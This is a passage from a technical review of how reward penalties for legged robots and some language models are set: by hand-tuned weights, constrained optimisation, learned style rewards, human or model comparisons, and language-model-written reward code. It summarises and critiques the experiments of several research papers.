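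Zhang, Klemm and colleagues avoided most of this tuning. They set every penalty weight to a power of ten, chosen so that each penalty contributed one or two orders of magnitude less than the task rewards. The same weights worked for both robots. If a designer rounds to the nearest power of ten, a weight of 0.01 could stand for anything from about 0.003 to 0.03. The table therefore shows at best roughly how the penalties trade off against task reward, and the rule for choosing the weights was meant to help the robots learn rather than to reflect how much task reward an owner would give up.

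Their penalty for undesired events is even coarser. A slipping foot, a turn faster than 2 radians per second and a collision between the robot's own limbs all carry the same weight of 1. Probably no one considers a slip exactly as bad as the robot hitting itself. The reasons for penalizing these events differ too. The team penalizes fast turns because they can disrupt the robot's estimate of its own position.

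A more precise penalty weight is not necessarily better evidence of what a designer wants. The joint-acceleration weight of 0.00000025, for example, is widely copied and only looks carefully tuned. Tang and colleagues likewise state that they based their reward on an existing software library.

Published tables are also incomplete. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten self-driving papers they studied fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt. Without these details, an observer can't work out what behaviour the reward would produce, which is the first step in inferring what the designers want.

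### What a reward table cannot settle

Inferring designers' wishes from a reward resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses two difficulties that apply to both. Different rewards can explain the same evidence equally well. The inference also needs a model of how people turn their wishes into choices, and that model will be partly wrong. The paper cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward.

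Collecting more reward tables does not necessarily help. In the quiet-steps example, suppose that about 95% of published rewards include the impact penalty. This could happen if every designer cares and nobody copies, if half care and 83% copy a template, or if none care and about 90% copy. An observer can distinguish these explanations only with other evidence, such as designers' accounts or the history of the code.

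Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann about a program that uses a single stream of data to learn both what people want and how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even if the program favours simple explanations, some simple but useless ones will always remain open to it.

A missing penalty is also ambiguous evidence of what designers want. A team may leave out a slip penalty because it doesn't mind slipping, or because it used reference motions in which the feet never slid.

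### Asking the designer for more evidence

An observer who can question the designer has more evidence than the final table alone. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its designer wants low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from a test list, a $7 non-stop flight. She never notices that the reward lacks a penalty for overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picks one during testing.

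The final reward shows only which flight she liked best. The active method offers her a choice between two rewards, one that would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she picks the second reward. If the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

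A robot's designer could answer similar questions. If she had to choose between a loud gait that uses 150 watts and a quiet one that uses 180, her choice would show whether quiet steps are worth an extra 30 watts to her. She would be judging behaviour she can see and hear, so she wouldn't need to know what a weight of 0.01 means.

In tests with 20 features, asking designers to choose from small sets of rewards gave better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. But the designers were simulated and followed the formula the method assumes, so the tests don't show how well people would answer. The method also can't find the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

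Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) ask the designer for a separate reward in each environment in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The observer multiplies the likelihoods of the designer's choices, so a candidate for the true reward is plausible only if it explains all of them. Suppose a designer's energy weight on flat ground is consistent with any true exchange rate from 0.006 to 0.95, and her weight on stairs with any rate from 0.002 to 0.03. Together, the two weights narrow the range to 0.006 to 0.03.

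Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 participants who designed rewards for a grid world and 60 who designed them for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them at once. Regret, the true reward lost by following the inferred reward instead of the true one, was 70% lower in new environments. Participants worked from a path the researchers had shown them, so the experiment measured how well they could express a given goal, which is easier than working out what they themselves want.

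The team also measured how many different rewards would produce the desired path in each environment. In environments where many rewards did, participants finished faster, but the robot learned less about the true reward and did worse in other environments. The same probably holds for walking robots. If almost any slip weight gives a good gait on a flat floor, the designer can choose one easily, but we can infer little from her choice about how much she minds slipping.

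Isaac Lab has separate default weights for seven robots, which seem to express one owner's wishes on several machines. They would help narrow down how much of one goal that owner would trade for another only if someone had tuned each set for its own robot.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that chooses new environments to test a reward in, so that the designer can correct it before the robot is in use. With simulated designers, the method recovered good rewards faster than picking environments at random or by how hard they looked. One useful test case was an almost empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

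## Can limits or automatic tuning replace hand-set weights?

A designer who wants a robot's motors to stay cool may not know how much reward to subtract for each newton-metre of torque, but can easily say that torque should average no more than 20 newton-metres. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit like this in physical units, and the training algorithm looks for a penalty weight that keeps the robot within it.

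The usual method maximizes

task return − λ × (cost − b)

where cost is the measured average, such as torque, and b is its limit. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works as a penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and updating λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (cost − b))

Here η is a step size. If the torque limit is 20 newton-metres, the robot averages 26 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × (26 − 20) = 0.06. If the stronger penalty then brings the average down to 17, λ falls by 0.03. λ can't go below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the robot for using more torque.

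In the earlier example, gait B scores 0.95 for tracking and uses 1 unit of energy, while gait C scores 0.99 and uses 8. Suppose the limit is an average of 4 units. When the multiplier λ is above about 0.0057, B scores higher after the penalty, so energy use drops below the limit and λ falls. When λ is lower, C scores higher and λ rises. λ therefore hovers around 0.0057, and the robot uses C about 43% of the time. A limit on an average still allows the robot to exceed it some of the time.

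Raising the limit by one unit would improve average tracking by 0.0057, which is the value of the multiplier. Unlike a hand-set weight, the multiplier measures how much the robot has to give up to meet the limit, so it is little guide to the designer's wishes, which are expressed in the limit itself.

### What limits saved on seven robots

In an early application of limits to legged robots, Kim, Oh and colleagues (*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, 2023) trained controllers for six four-legged robots and an Atlas humanoid in simulation, and ran two of the controllers on real robots. The reward had only three terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions. Eleven limits covered everything else. Some restricted how often an event could happen. For example, parts other than the feet could touch something in at most 2.5% of time steps. Others restricted an average, such as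 the sliding speed of feet on the ground, which was limited to 0.2 metres per second.

Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. For each limit, they add log(b − c) ÷ t to the return, where b is the limit, c is the robot's current value for the limited quantity, and t is 100. The slope of this term, 1 ÷ (t × (b − c)), acts as a penalty weight. It rises from 0.1 when c is 0.1 below the limit to 1 when c is 0.01 below. The logarithm is undefined when c exceeds the limit, and an untrained robot exceeds most of the limits, so the team temporarily sets each limit just above the robot's current value and tightens it as the robot improves.

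To show how much tuning this saves, they started from a simple reward for speed and low torque. The resulting robot bumped its body and legs, slid its feet and did not trot. Fixing all three faults with penalties took nine rounds of training. They raised the slip weight from 1 to 100 to 10,000, which slowed the robot down, and then lowered it to 1,000. With limits, fixing the faults took three rounds, one for each. The final policies were similar, with feet sliding at 0.12 metres per second under the penalties and 0.09 under the limits. But the method's inventors did the tuning in both cases and changed the weights in large jumps, so another engineer might not save as many rounds.

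Their test of transfer is stronger evidence. They tuned a 12-term reward for the four-legged robot Raibo, then reused it on the ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy, changing only the torque weight to account for mass. The ANYmal followed commands poorly and held its hips far from their normal position, because the pose penalty was too small for it. With the limits tuned for Raibo, the ANYmal followed commands about as well as Raibo did.

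Limits did not remove all the tuning between robots. The weights on commands and smoothness were the same for all seven, but the torque weight, before a correction for mass, ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah. The required foot clearance was 5, 7 or 15 centimetres, depending on the robot's size. The team could read the limits on joint speed and torque from each robot's description file, but the range for Atlas's hips was a judgement about how its walk should look. They set it by watching online videos of the robot, so that it would not spread its legs too far.

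### Limits on energy and tokens

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used true multipliers to train BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall. They limited its motors to 60 joules over 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 metres per second, an average of 2.5 watts. For comparison, they tried nine fixed weights on an energy penalty. Low weights saved too little energy, and high ones made the robot fall. The policy trained with a fixed penalty used about 2.3 times as much energy as the one trained with the limit. (The multiplier update printed in the paper has the wrong sign, and would weaken the penalty when the robot used too much energy. This is presumably a misprint.)

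The team chose the 60-joule limit by searching from the ordinary policy's energy consumption, not from a battery's capacity or an owner's request. Each search took about four hours. Walking at 0.15 and 0.2 metres per second required new limits of 70 and 80 joules, respectively. The reward also kept 12 terms with hand-set weights.

Huang and colleagues could not simply turn those terms into limits, because training became less stable as they added more limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes the same problem with multiplier methods. Huang's team suggests that many limits are harder to satisfy at once on humanoids because they have fewer workable gaits than four-legged robots. However, Kim and colleagues trained the simulated Atlas with eleven limits, so it is possible to train a two-legged robot with many.

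Language model developers can limit length in the same way. With a fixed length penalty, a weight that suits a model at the start of training may be too strong once its responses have become shorter. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, set a target length T and let a multiplier adjust the weight. A response earns

±1 − λ × max(0, length ÷ T − 1)

with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The result can't fall below −1. After each batch, λ changes by η × (average length ÷ T − 1). If T is 4,000 tokens, responses average 9,000 and η is 0.005, λ rises by 0.00625.

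The table shows results on four sets of competition maths problems, for models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Target length | Length weight | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | None | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| 1.5 billion | 4,000 | Fixed | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| 1.5 billion | 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion | None | None | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| 4 billion | 12,000 | Fixed | 73.5% | 15,953 |
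| 4 billion | 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| 4 billion | 8,000 | Fixed | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| 4 billion | 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adaptive weight did better at the first two targets and made almost no difference at the third. The fixed weight in each pair was the starting value of the adaptive one, so these results don't show that adapting a weight beats choosing a good fixed weight.

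The targets also predict response length poorly. Responses to the test problems exceeded the target in every case, because the limit applies to the average over the training questions. On the training questions, the smaller model ended up writing about 2,000 tokens per response, half its target.

### Raising the penalty before the robot falls

A multiplier usually starts near zero and rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. If the robot needs a weight of 0.6 to stay below 20 newton-metres, and each update adds at most 0.06, the robot will exceed the limit for at least ten updates. In simulation this only uses computing time, but a heavy robot that learns in the real world could fall and break.

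*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) proposes ROGER, a method that recalculates the weights at every time step. To get each penalty's weight, it divides the estimated penalty by that penalty's threshold and squares the result. The weights add up to 1, and the task reward gets the remainder. Suppose a robot may roll or pitch by at most 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If it is rolling by 0.1 and pitching by 0.05, the roll penalty gets a weight of 0.25, the pitch penalty 0.0625 and the reward for forward speed 0.6875. If the penalty weights would add up to more than 1, the method scales them down and gives speed no weight.

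A simulated Unitree B1, a four-legged robot weighing 60 kilograms, reached 0.6 metres per second when trained with ROGER and exceeded the tilt limits once in 50,000 time steps. A carefully chosen fixed penalty was nearly as safe, with three violations in 25,000 steps, but the robot reached only about 0.3 metres per second. (The paper gives ROGER's advantage as 50%, although judging by these speeds it was about twice as fast.) With a multiplier, the robot tilted by around 20 degrees during training.

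A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in just under an hour, without falling in any of five trials. It reached 0.1 metres per second after about 10 minutes and 0.3 after about 40. The method offers less protection to less stable machines. A simulated one-legged hopper travelled 20% further than with its standard reward and used 57% less torque, but Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong could not guarantee that it would not fall.

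ROGER's thresholds also work as weights. Doubling the roll threshold to 0.4 radians would reduce the penalty's weight at 0.1 radians from 0.25 to 0.0625. The threshold therefore affects how the robot trades speed for steadiness even when the robot is far from tipping over.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* favours another way to avoid multipliers, called Constraints as Terminations. Each violation has some chance of ending the attempt, which forfeits the remaining reward. The method works with an ordinary training algorithm, and adding more limits requires almost no extra computation.

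### Protecting the task from the penalties

Limits restrain the robot's pursuit of the task, while some other methods stop the auxiliary terms from interfering with it. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) to look for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible.

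EIPO trains two policies side by side. The first maximizes only task return and serves as a baseline. The second minimizes energy − α × task return, and the multiplier α rises whenever this policy earns less task return than the baseline.

In simulation, they trained a Unitree Go1 to run as fast as it could. It reached 2.86 metres per second with EIPO, 2.12 with no energy term, and between 1.37 and 1.64 with eight fixed energy weights. Training with no energy term must have missed faster gaits that the term helped EIPO find. They suggest that changing the weight during training made the difference.

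The real robot reached about 2.5 metres per second with EIPO and was still accelerating when the test ended, compared with 1.5 for a policy with a fixed energy weight. The team did not try the task-only policy on the real robot because it looked unsafe in simulation.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, treat auxiliary terms as advice that may be wrong. Their method learns how far to trust a designer's heuristic, using two levels of optimization. The inner level trains a policy on a blended reward:

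f(state, action) + φ₂(state) × task reward + φ₃(state) × heuristic

The outer level adjusts f, φ₂ and φ₃ so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. It finds the direction of each adjustment by calculating how a small change in the blend would shift the trained policy and how that shift would change the task return.

They tested this on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 500. One heuristic rewarded the actions of a policy known to be bad. Adding it directly to the task reward gave a score of 9, while the two-level method scored 476. With a helpful heuristic, the two-level method scored only slightly lower than direct addition, 487 compared with 499. In another test, they quadrupled the torque penalty on a simulated running cheetah. Ordinary training then made no progress, but the cheetah still learned to run with the two-level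 method.

The cheetah result is a success if the designer added the torque penalty to help the robot learn. But if she wanted gentle movement for its own sake, the method overrode the penalty against her wishes, because its outer objective measures only forward progress.

The three gaits show the same problem. A and B track equally well, so the two-level method doesn't favor B, although B uses a fifth of the energy. EIPO would rank B above A, but C above both, because C tracks slightly better and EIPO never trades task performance for energy savings. A designer who would accept slightly worse tracking for a large energy saving can't express that preference in either method without changing the task objective, which requires a weight or a limit.

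### Choosing the gait while the robot walks

Designers can also leave some choices to whoever operates the robot. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained one policy for a Unitree Go1 with eight adjustable settings: three for the relative timing of the feet, and one each for step frequency, body height, pitch, stance width and how high the feet lift. They varied the settings at random during training and used six reward terms to penalize the robot for departing from them.

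The robot trained only on flat ground, but an operator could then lower its body to get under a bar 22 centimetres high, make it step higher to climb stairs, or widen its stance before someone shoved it.

Some settings also worked better than a policy trained without gait terms. In simulation, trotting at 1 metre per second used 24 watts, compared with 35 for that policy. On platforms up to 16 centimetres high, the trotting robot lasted 88% of the full time on average, compared with 83% for the policy without gait terms. On flat ground, however, the policy without gait terms followed commands slightly better, especially while running and turning fast.

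An operator's settings are also easier to interpret than a weight, since they are in centimetres and steps per second and apply to a situation the operator can see. But ten other penalty terms, including those for slip, torque and collisions, keep fixed weights that the operator can't change.

### What people still choose

Each of these methods removes some tuning, but none removes all of it.

| Method | What the algorithm adjusts | What people still set |
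|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pressure to stay within each limit | Limits, three reward weights, steepness of the barrier |
| Huang and colleagues, *ECO* | Multipliers for energy and left-right symmetry | Two limits, 12 reward weights |
| Li and colleagues, *LEASH* | Length weight | Target length, starting weight, step size |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | Weights on the task and penalties | Thresholds |
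| Mahankali and colleagues | Weight on the task relative to energy | Priority of the task, energy formula, starting weight |
| Gupta and colleagues | Trust in the heuristic | Task reward, heuristic |
| Margolis and Agrawal | None of the weights | Reward weights, then eight settings during use |

Some of the remaining settings strongly affect the results. When Kim and colleagues reduced t from 100 to 10, their robot stayed further inside its limits but earned less task reward. When they raised it to 1,000, unwanted body motion reached 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. Li and colleagues used a step size ten times larger for the 8,000-token target than for the other two, although they write that one default setting for the multiplier works across models and tasks.

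Mahankali and colleagues started EIPO with an energy weight of 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground. They also added a bonus of 200 for staying up, so the robot would not end attempts early to save energy.

Limits work best for preferences that have a real threshold, such as staying within a motor's rated torque or fitting under a bar. But most people who want a robot to save energy would like it to use less, not just stay below a threshold. A limit of 60 joules treats a gait that uses 59 as no worse than one that uses 40, though most owners would prefer the one that uses 40.

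Choosing a limit can involve the same trade-off as choosing a weight. When Li and colleagues lowered the adaptive target for the larger model from 12,000 tokens to 8,000, responses became about 2,400 tokens shorter and accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. The algorithm can meet either target, but a person has to decide whether the shorter responses are worth the lost accuracy. That decision is still easier than judging a penalty weight of 0.2, because the person can compare the options in tokens and correct answers.

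## Can the terms be learned from movement data or human comparisons?

Most people can tell a natural walk from an odd one, but few could say how many points to deduct for a heavy footstep. Designers can use that ability by giving a program recordings of good movement, or by having someone pick the better of two attempts. The program then works out a reward from the recordings or choices, so nobody has to write a formula for stomping or choose its weight.

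### How a classifier becomes a style reward

Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced adversarial motion priors, the best-known way to learn style from recordings, for computer animation in 2021. Escontrela and colleagues used the method for their A1 robot, with 4.5 seconds of recordings of a dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot.

They first converted each frame of the recording into joint angles, joint speeds, foot positions and body velocities for the robot. A classifier network, the discriminator, then takes two consecutive frames and outputs a number D. Training pushes D towards 1 if the frames come from the dog and towards −1 if they come from the robot, by minimizing

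average of (D − 1)² for the dog + average of (D + 1)² for the robot + 5 × average of (slope of D)² for the dog

The last term stops D from changing steeply around the recorded movements, which makes training more stable. A second formula turns D into a style reward between 0 and 1:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

Movement that the classifier identifies as the dog's (D = 1) earns 1 point. If the classifier can't tell (D = 0), the movement earns 0.75, and if it identifies the movement as the robot's (D = −1), the movement earns nothing. The policy trains on

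total reward = 0.35 × task reward + 0.65 × style reward

Training alternates between the policy and the classifier. As the robot's movement becomes more like the dog's, the classifier has to find subtler differences. The team ran 5,280 simulated robots at once and collected 4.2 years of experience in 16 hours.

The two weights still set an exchange rate between task reward and style reward. If perfect speed is worth 1 point of task reward, an error of 0.1 metres per second lowers the total by 0.033 points, and an increase of about 0.05 in the style reward makes up for it. The designer chooses this one rate instead of a separate rate for each of 13 hand-written style terms.

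However, the style reward doesn't put a fixed price on any particular movement. Leaving aside the slope term, the best possible classifier outputs D = (d − p) ÷ (d + p), where d is how often a movement occurs in the dog's recording and p is how often the robot makes it. Substituting this into the second formula gives

style reward = 1 − (p ÷ (d + p))²

A movement gets a reward of 0.75 if the robot makes it as often as the dog does, 0.44 if the robot makes it three times as often, and 0.94 if the robot makes it a third as often. The reward for a trotting step therefore depends on how much the robot already trots. Nobody can look up how much the system penalizes a sliding foot, as they could with a table of penalties.

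### Whose preferences do the recordings contain?

A dog's gait suits its muscles, tendons, weight and legs, and doesn't reflect what a person wants from a robot. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second, the A1 robot changed from a pace to a canter, as an animal might. An owner who wants a quiet robot indoors, or a steady camera on its back, might want neither gait.

The human preference here is roughly "move like this dog". People also choose the dog, the clips and the measurements the classifier receives. If these measurements leave out body height, for example, the style reward cannot directly penalize a crouch.

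Recordings can also come from machines. In *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. It learned to walk from the recorded movements of another trained policy, and to duck under a table from movements that an optimizer had calculated. If the earlier policy was trained with hand-written penalties, as most are, the classifier would pass some of their effects on to the new robot.

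The same robot can stand up on its hind legs, and the team had to teach it to sit back down. With hand-written rewards alone, it fell forward onto outstretched front legs. This worked in simulation, but on the real robot the impact pushed the torque in the knees past the safety threshold. Vollenweider and colleagues recorded the robot standing up and reversed the recording instead of tuning the rewards. The front wheels leave the ground at zero speed when the robot rises, so they touch down at zero speed in the reversed version. A policy trained on the reversed recording squatted, then tipped forward, which softened the landing.

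In this case, a recording served the same purpose as a contact-force penalty. The wish for a gentle landing still came from the designers, who knew what was wrong with the first attempt and found an example without that fault.

### When learned and hand-written style conflict

Kang, Park and colleagues (July 2026), in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, found that adding a learned style reward to a full set of hand-written terms can fail badly. They trained HOUND, a 45-kilogram four-legged robot, to run over obstacles, and compared their method with adversarial motion priors.

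Both methods learned from the same 15.5 hours of trotting and bounding on flat ground. An optimizer generated all of this data in about eight minutes, so it doesn't reflect any animal's habits. The team did shape the movements, however, by choosing to penalize the body's largest pitch angle when generating the bounding data but not the trotting data.

In the main comparison, the motion-prior policies were trained with the task reward and a few penalties on torque, joint acceleration, jerky commands and early failure. They succeeded about as often on flat ground as policies trained with the team's method, but used more energy per metre there and on hurdles and stepping stones.

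The team then added nine hand-written style terms, including ones for foot clearance, slipping, air time and normal posture. The robot no longer walked reliably. It followed commands poorly, stuck too closely to the recorded movements or lost its regular gait. With the trotting data, it almost never got over the hurdles.

Kang and colleagues attribute the failure to too many restrictions at once. The classifier favoured movements close to those on flat ground, and the style terms further restricted how the feet could swing and land. The hurdles, which were 22 to 79 centimetres high, required movements that neither allowed for. Bounding data caused less trouble because a bounding robot lifts its legs in pairs and spends time in the air.

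The conflict can be large. One style term penalizes the squared vertical speed of the body with a weight of 0.4. To raise its body by 40 centimetres in a jump, a robot has to take off at about 2.8 metres per second. At that moment the term subtracts 3.1 points, while following the commanded speed perfectly adds only 1.5.

The hand-written terms can't be the whole explanation, though, because policies trained with them but without recordings learned to cross obstacles, with success rates that varied widely between terrains. The two kinds of style may also have been poorly balanced. The team kept the same reward weights as in its other tests, so a weaker style reward or weaker hand-written terms might have worked. The experiment shows that two reasonable descriptions of good movement can conflict when the task changes, but not that they always will.

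### Penalties that stay beside a learned style

Many systems keep a smaller set of penalties for the motors. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion*, use the reward

0.2 × task + 0.8 × learned style + 0.5 × regularization

The regularization part penalizes torque, action rate, joint acceleration and torque above the motors' limit, and adds a bonus for air time. Vollenweider and colleagues also penalize torque, joint speed and joint acceleration in every task.

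These penalties can be small. If twelve joints each apply 10 newton-metres, the torque penalty in the formula above is 0.006 points, compared with up to 0.8 for style. But they cover motor torques and commands, which a recording of a dog doesn't contain. Escontrela and colleagues trained their policy without such penalties and still ran it on a real robot, so the penalties are not always necessary.

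The supply of recordings is another limit. Chen and colleagues describe recordings of real dogs as scarce, short and missing many speeds, so they trained a second network to generate the movements between a given start and end pose. Its training penalizes feet that slide near the ground and joints that bend past the robot's limits. The designers' preference for firm footing is thus built into the program that generates the data, much as Yang and colleagues built it into their reference movements by holding planted feet still.

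A style reward also reproduces whatever is in its data. One of the four gaits that Chen and colleagues taught their robot keeps the left front foot off the ground, so a classifier trained on that gait gives a limping robot a high score.

### Inferring the reward behind a walk

A motion classifier's score is tied to the policy the classifier was trained against. Inverse reinforcement learning is instead meant to recover a reward that can be reused elsewhere. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Infer and Adapt* with a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot.

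The demonstrations came from a trained policy, not a person. The researchers calculated a walking motion from the geometry of Cassie's legs, then trained that policy to copy it using a hand-written imitation reward. Each round of inverse reinforcement learning compares the demonstrations with the current policy's movements, adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations score higher, and improves the policy under the new reward. The team avoided a discount factor because demonstrations don't specify one and a wrong guess can badly distort the inferred reward.

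They then trained new policies on rough ground. The baseline reward had only three terms: rewards for forward speed and for staying upright, and a penalty on action size. The table shows the average forward speed in metres per second with and without the learned reward.

| Terrain | Baseline reward | Baseline plus learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random bumps | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gradual bumps | 0.40 | 0.80 |
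| Gravel | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Cassie walked at least twice as fast on all three, and less jerkily. The reward was learned on flat ground, so some of it carried over to new terrain. But the baseline was weak, with no terms for torque, smoothness or foot contact, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward would improve on a carefully tuned one.

The reward inferred from walking also made Cassie hop, with both feet briefly in the air at each step, and drift further sideways. Wu and colleagues reduced the hopping by adding three hand-written terms to keep the pelvis orientation, pelvis pitch and body velocity close to those of the flat-ground walk.

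The team had chosen these terms by analysing the learned reward, which is a neural network and so doesn't list a weight for each term. A standard method for tracing a network's output to its inputs gave no meaningful results, so they trained a simpler network to imitate the reward, using features such as leg angles, foot forces and angular momentum. They constrained this network so that its output could only rise as any input rose. The most important features were the body's sideways speed, the pitch of the pelvis and the forces under the two feet.

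This list gives a designer an idea of what to regulate. It does not show how much speed anyone would give up for a steadier pelvis, and the original demonstrations came from a program rather than a person.

### Learning from comparisons

A comparison can reveal such a trade-off without a demonstration. In the earlier example, someone who prefers gait B to gait C values one unit of energy at more than about 0.0057 points of tracking. If the same person also prefers gait C to a robot that stands still, the value is below 0.124.

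Researchers learn a reward from many such answers using the same Bradley–Terry formula as language model developers, but they score a clip by summing the rewards for all its steps. An answer applies to the whole clip, so the network has to infer which steps made the difference. If the quieter clips also happen to be slower, it may learn to reward slowness, just as reward models for text learned to reward length.

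Learning from human comparisons may require people to judge thousands of pairs of attempts. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces these judges with a small language model, GPT-4o mini. A person writes an instruction, such as a request for a bounding gait, and some criteria. The model receives the commands, the body's speed, height and tilt, and the foot contacts as numbers, without watching the robot. It labels one attempt as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each query covers five pairs, and the labels for a full training run cost about $2.50 to $3.

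Jian and colleagues trained a network to predict these labels and added its predicted reward to the hand-written reward for the task. They gave the two equal weight for most tasks, but multiplied the predicted reward by 50 for a backflip, whose hand-written reward includes some large terms.

At a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, a simulated Unitree Go2 took 2.78 steps per second with the ordinary reward alone, 4.54 with instructions for a fast cadence and 1.67 with instructions for a slow one. For two robotic hands, the success rate rose from 92% to 99% at pouring from a kettle and from 91% to 97% at passing a ball. With the language model's labels, the simulated Go2 also learned to turn a full 360 degrees in a backflip, compared with an average of 49 degrees without them. To make the backflip easier to learn, both versions first learned to jump, started some attempts in mid-air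 and trained with a lighter body.

The cadence results show that comparisons can convey a preference that would be awkward to write as a formula. The network needed the last eight steps of the robot's history to reward a cadence, because a single moment isn't enough to determine how often the feet land. But the designer still had to state the preference. A designer who didn't think to mention noise would get a quiet robot only if the language model happened to favor one, and the model had no measurements of sound or impact force to judge by.

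The learned reward also changed during training. Early on, the language model might rank a robot that stands above one that lies down, and later it might compare details of their gaits. Jian and colleagues retrained the reward network on recent attempts only. When they used attempts from the whole of training instead, the robot turned just 40 degrees in its backflip. Because the reward that taught the robot best kept changing, it is a poor record of what anyone ultimately wanted.

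### Why a learned reward may need its own regularizer

A learned reward is most accurate for movements like those in its training data. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so it tends to find movements that the reward network overrates. Suppose that 1,000 gaits are equally good and the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The highest-scoring gait will be overrated by about 0.32 points on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. Cassie's hopping may be an example, since the demonstrations showed a walk.

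Each of the methods above has some protection against errors in the learned reward. In adversarial motion priors, the slope term keeps the classifier from reacting too sharply to small differences from the recording. Jian and colleagues average the predictions of the best three of nine networks. They also assume that 15% of the language model's labels are random, so if the network predicts a preference with probability P, training uses

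0.85P + 0.075

A confident prediction that contradicts a label can then add at most about 2.6 to the training loss, rather than an unlimited amount, so one bad label can't change the reward very much.

The KL penalty keeps a language model close to a starting model that already writes well. A robot trained from scratch starts with a policy that makes it fall over, so the same penalty would keep it close to unwanted behavior.

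Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, therefore regularize the reward instead of the policy. They choose the reward that maximizes

fit to the comparisons + λ × expected return of the current policy

The second term is the return that the current policy would earn under the new reward. If two rewards explain the comparisons equally well, the method picks the one under which the robot's current behaviour scores higher, which tends to keep the new reward close to the one that produced that behaviour. The paper calls the term "agent preference", but it is a score and doesn't represent anyone's wishes. If the current policy had bad habits, the term would also favour rewards that score them highly.

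The team tested the method on Walker, a simulated two-legged body that moves in a plane, where the maximum return is 1,000. PEBBLE, an earlier method without the term, reached about 500, while the method with the term reached about 900. More frequent comparisons raised the return further.

The comparisons came from a program that used the true reward to pick the better clip, with some deliberate mistakes to imitate human raters. For Walker, that reward covers an upright posture, the height of the torso and forward movement. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can recover a goal somebody has already written down. It doesn't show whether they would also capture a rater's dislike of stomping or trembling, which a designer would need to stop writing penalties by hand.

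The regularizer also requires setting λ by hand. Lowering λ improved the results up to a point, but at zero the method becomes PEBBLE. Chakraborty and colleagues had to try several values to find the useful range, as robot designers do with a torque penalty.

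## Can language models write the penalties that people leave unstated?

A language model can write a reward function as code, so people can inspect every term and weight. Its training text covers much of what people like and dislike, and probably includes reward functions that other teams wrote for robots. A designer who asks only for a robot that runs might therefore hope to get penalties on torque and stomping as well.

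*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later systems. It gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code with the reward code removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each. The system kept the reward whose policy scored highest on a separate measure of success, such as whether a robot hand had completed the task. GPT-4 then received the values that each term of that reward had taken during training and wrote 16 revised versions. After five rounds, the best rewards outperformed experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

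GPT-4 sometimes added penalties without any task-specific prompting. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and a revised reward subtracted 0.2 times this penalty on the object's spin ω:

exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

People plausibly want controlled turning, but the formula hardly expresses that preference. The term is named an angular velocity penalty in the code, yet above the threshold it shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 points at 0.6 radians per second to 0.001 at 1.5.

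### Why useful penalties drop out

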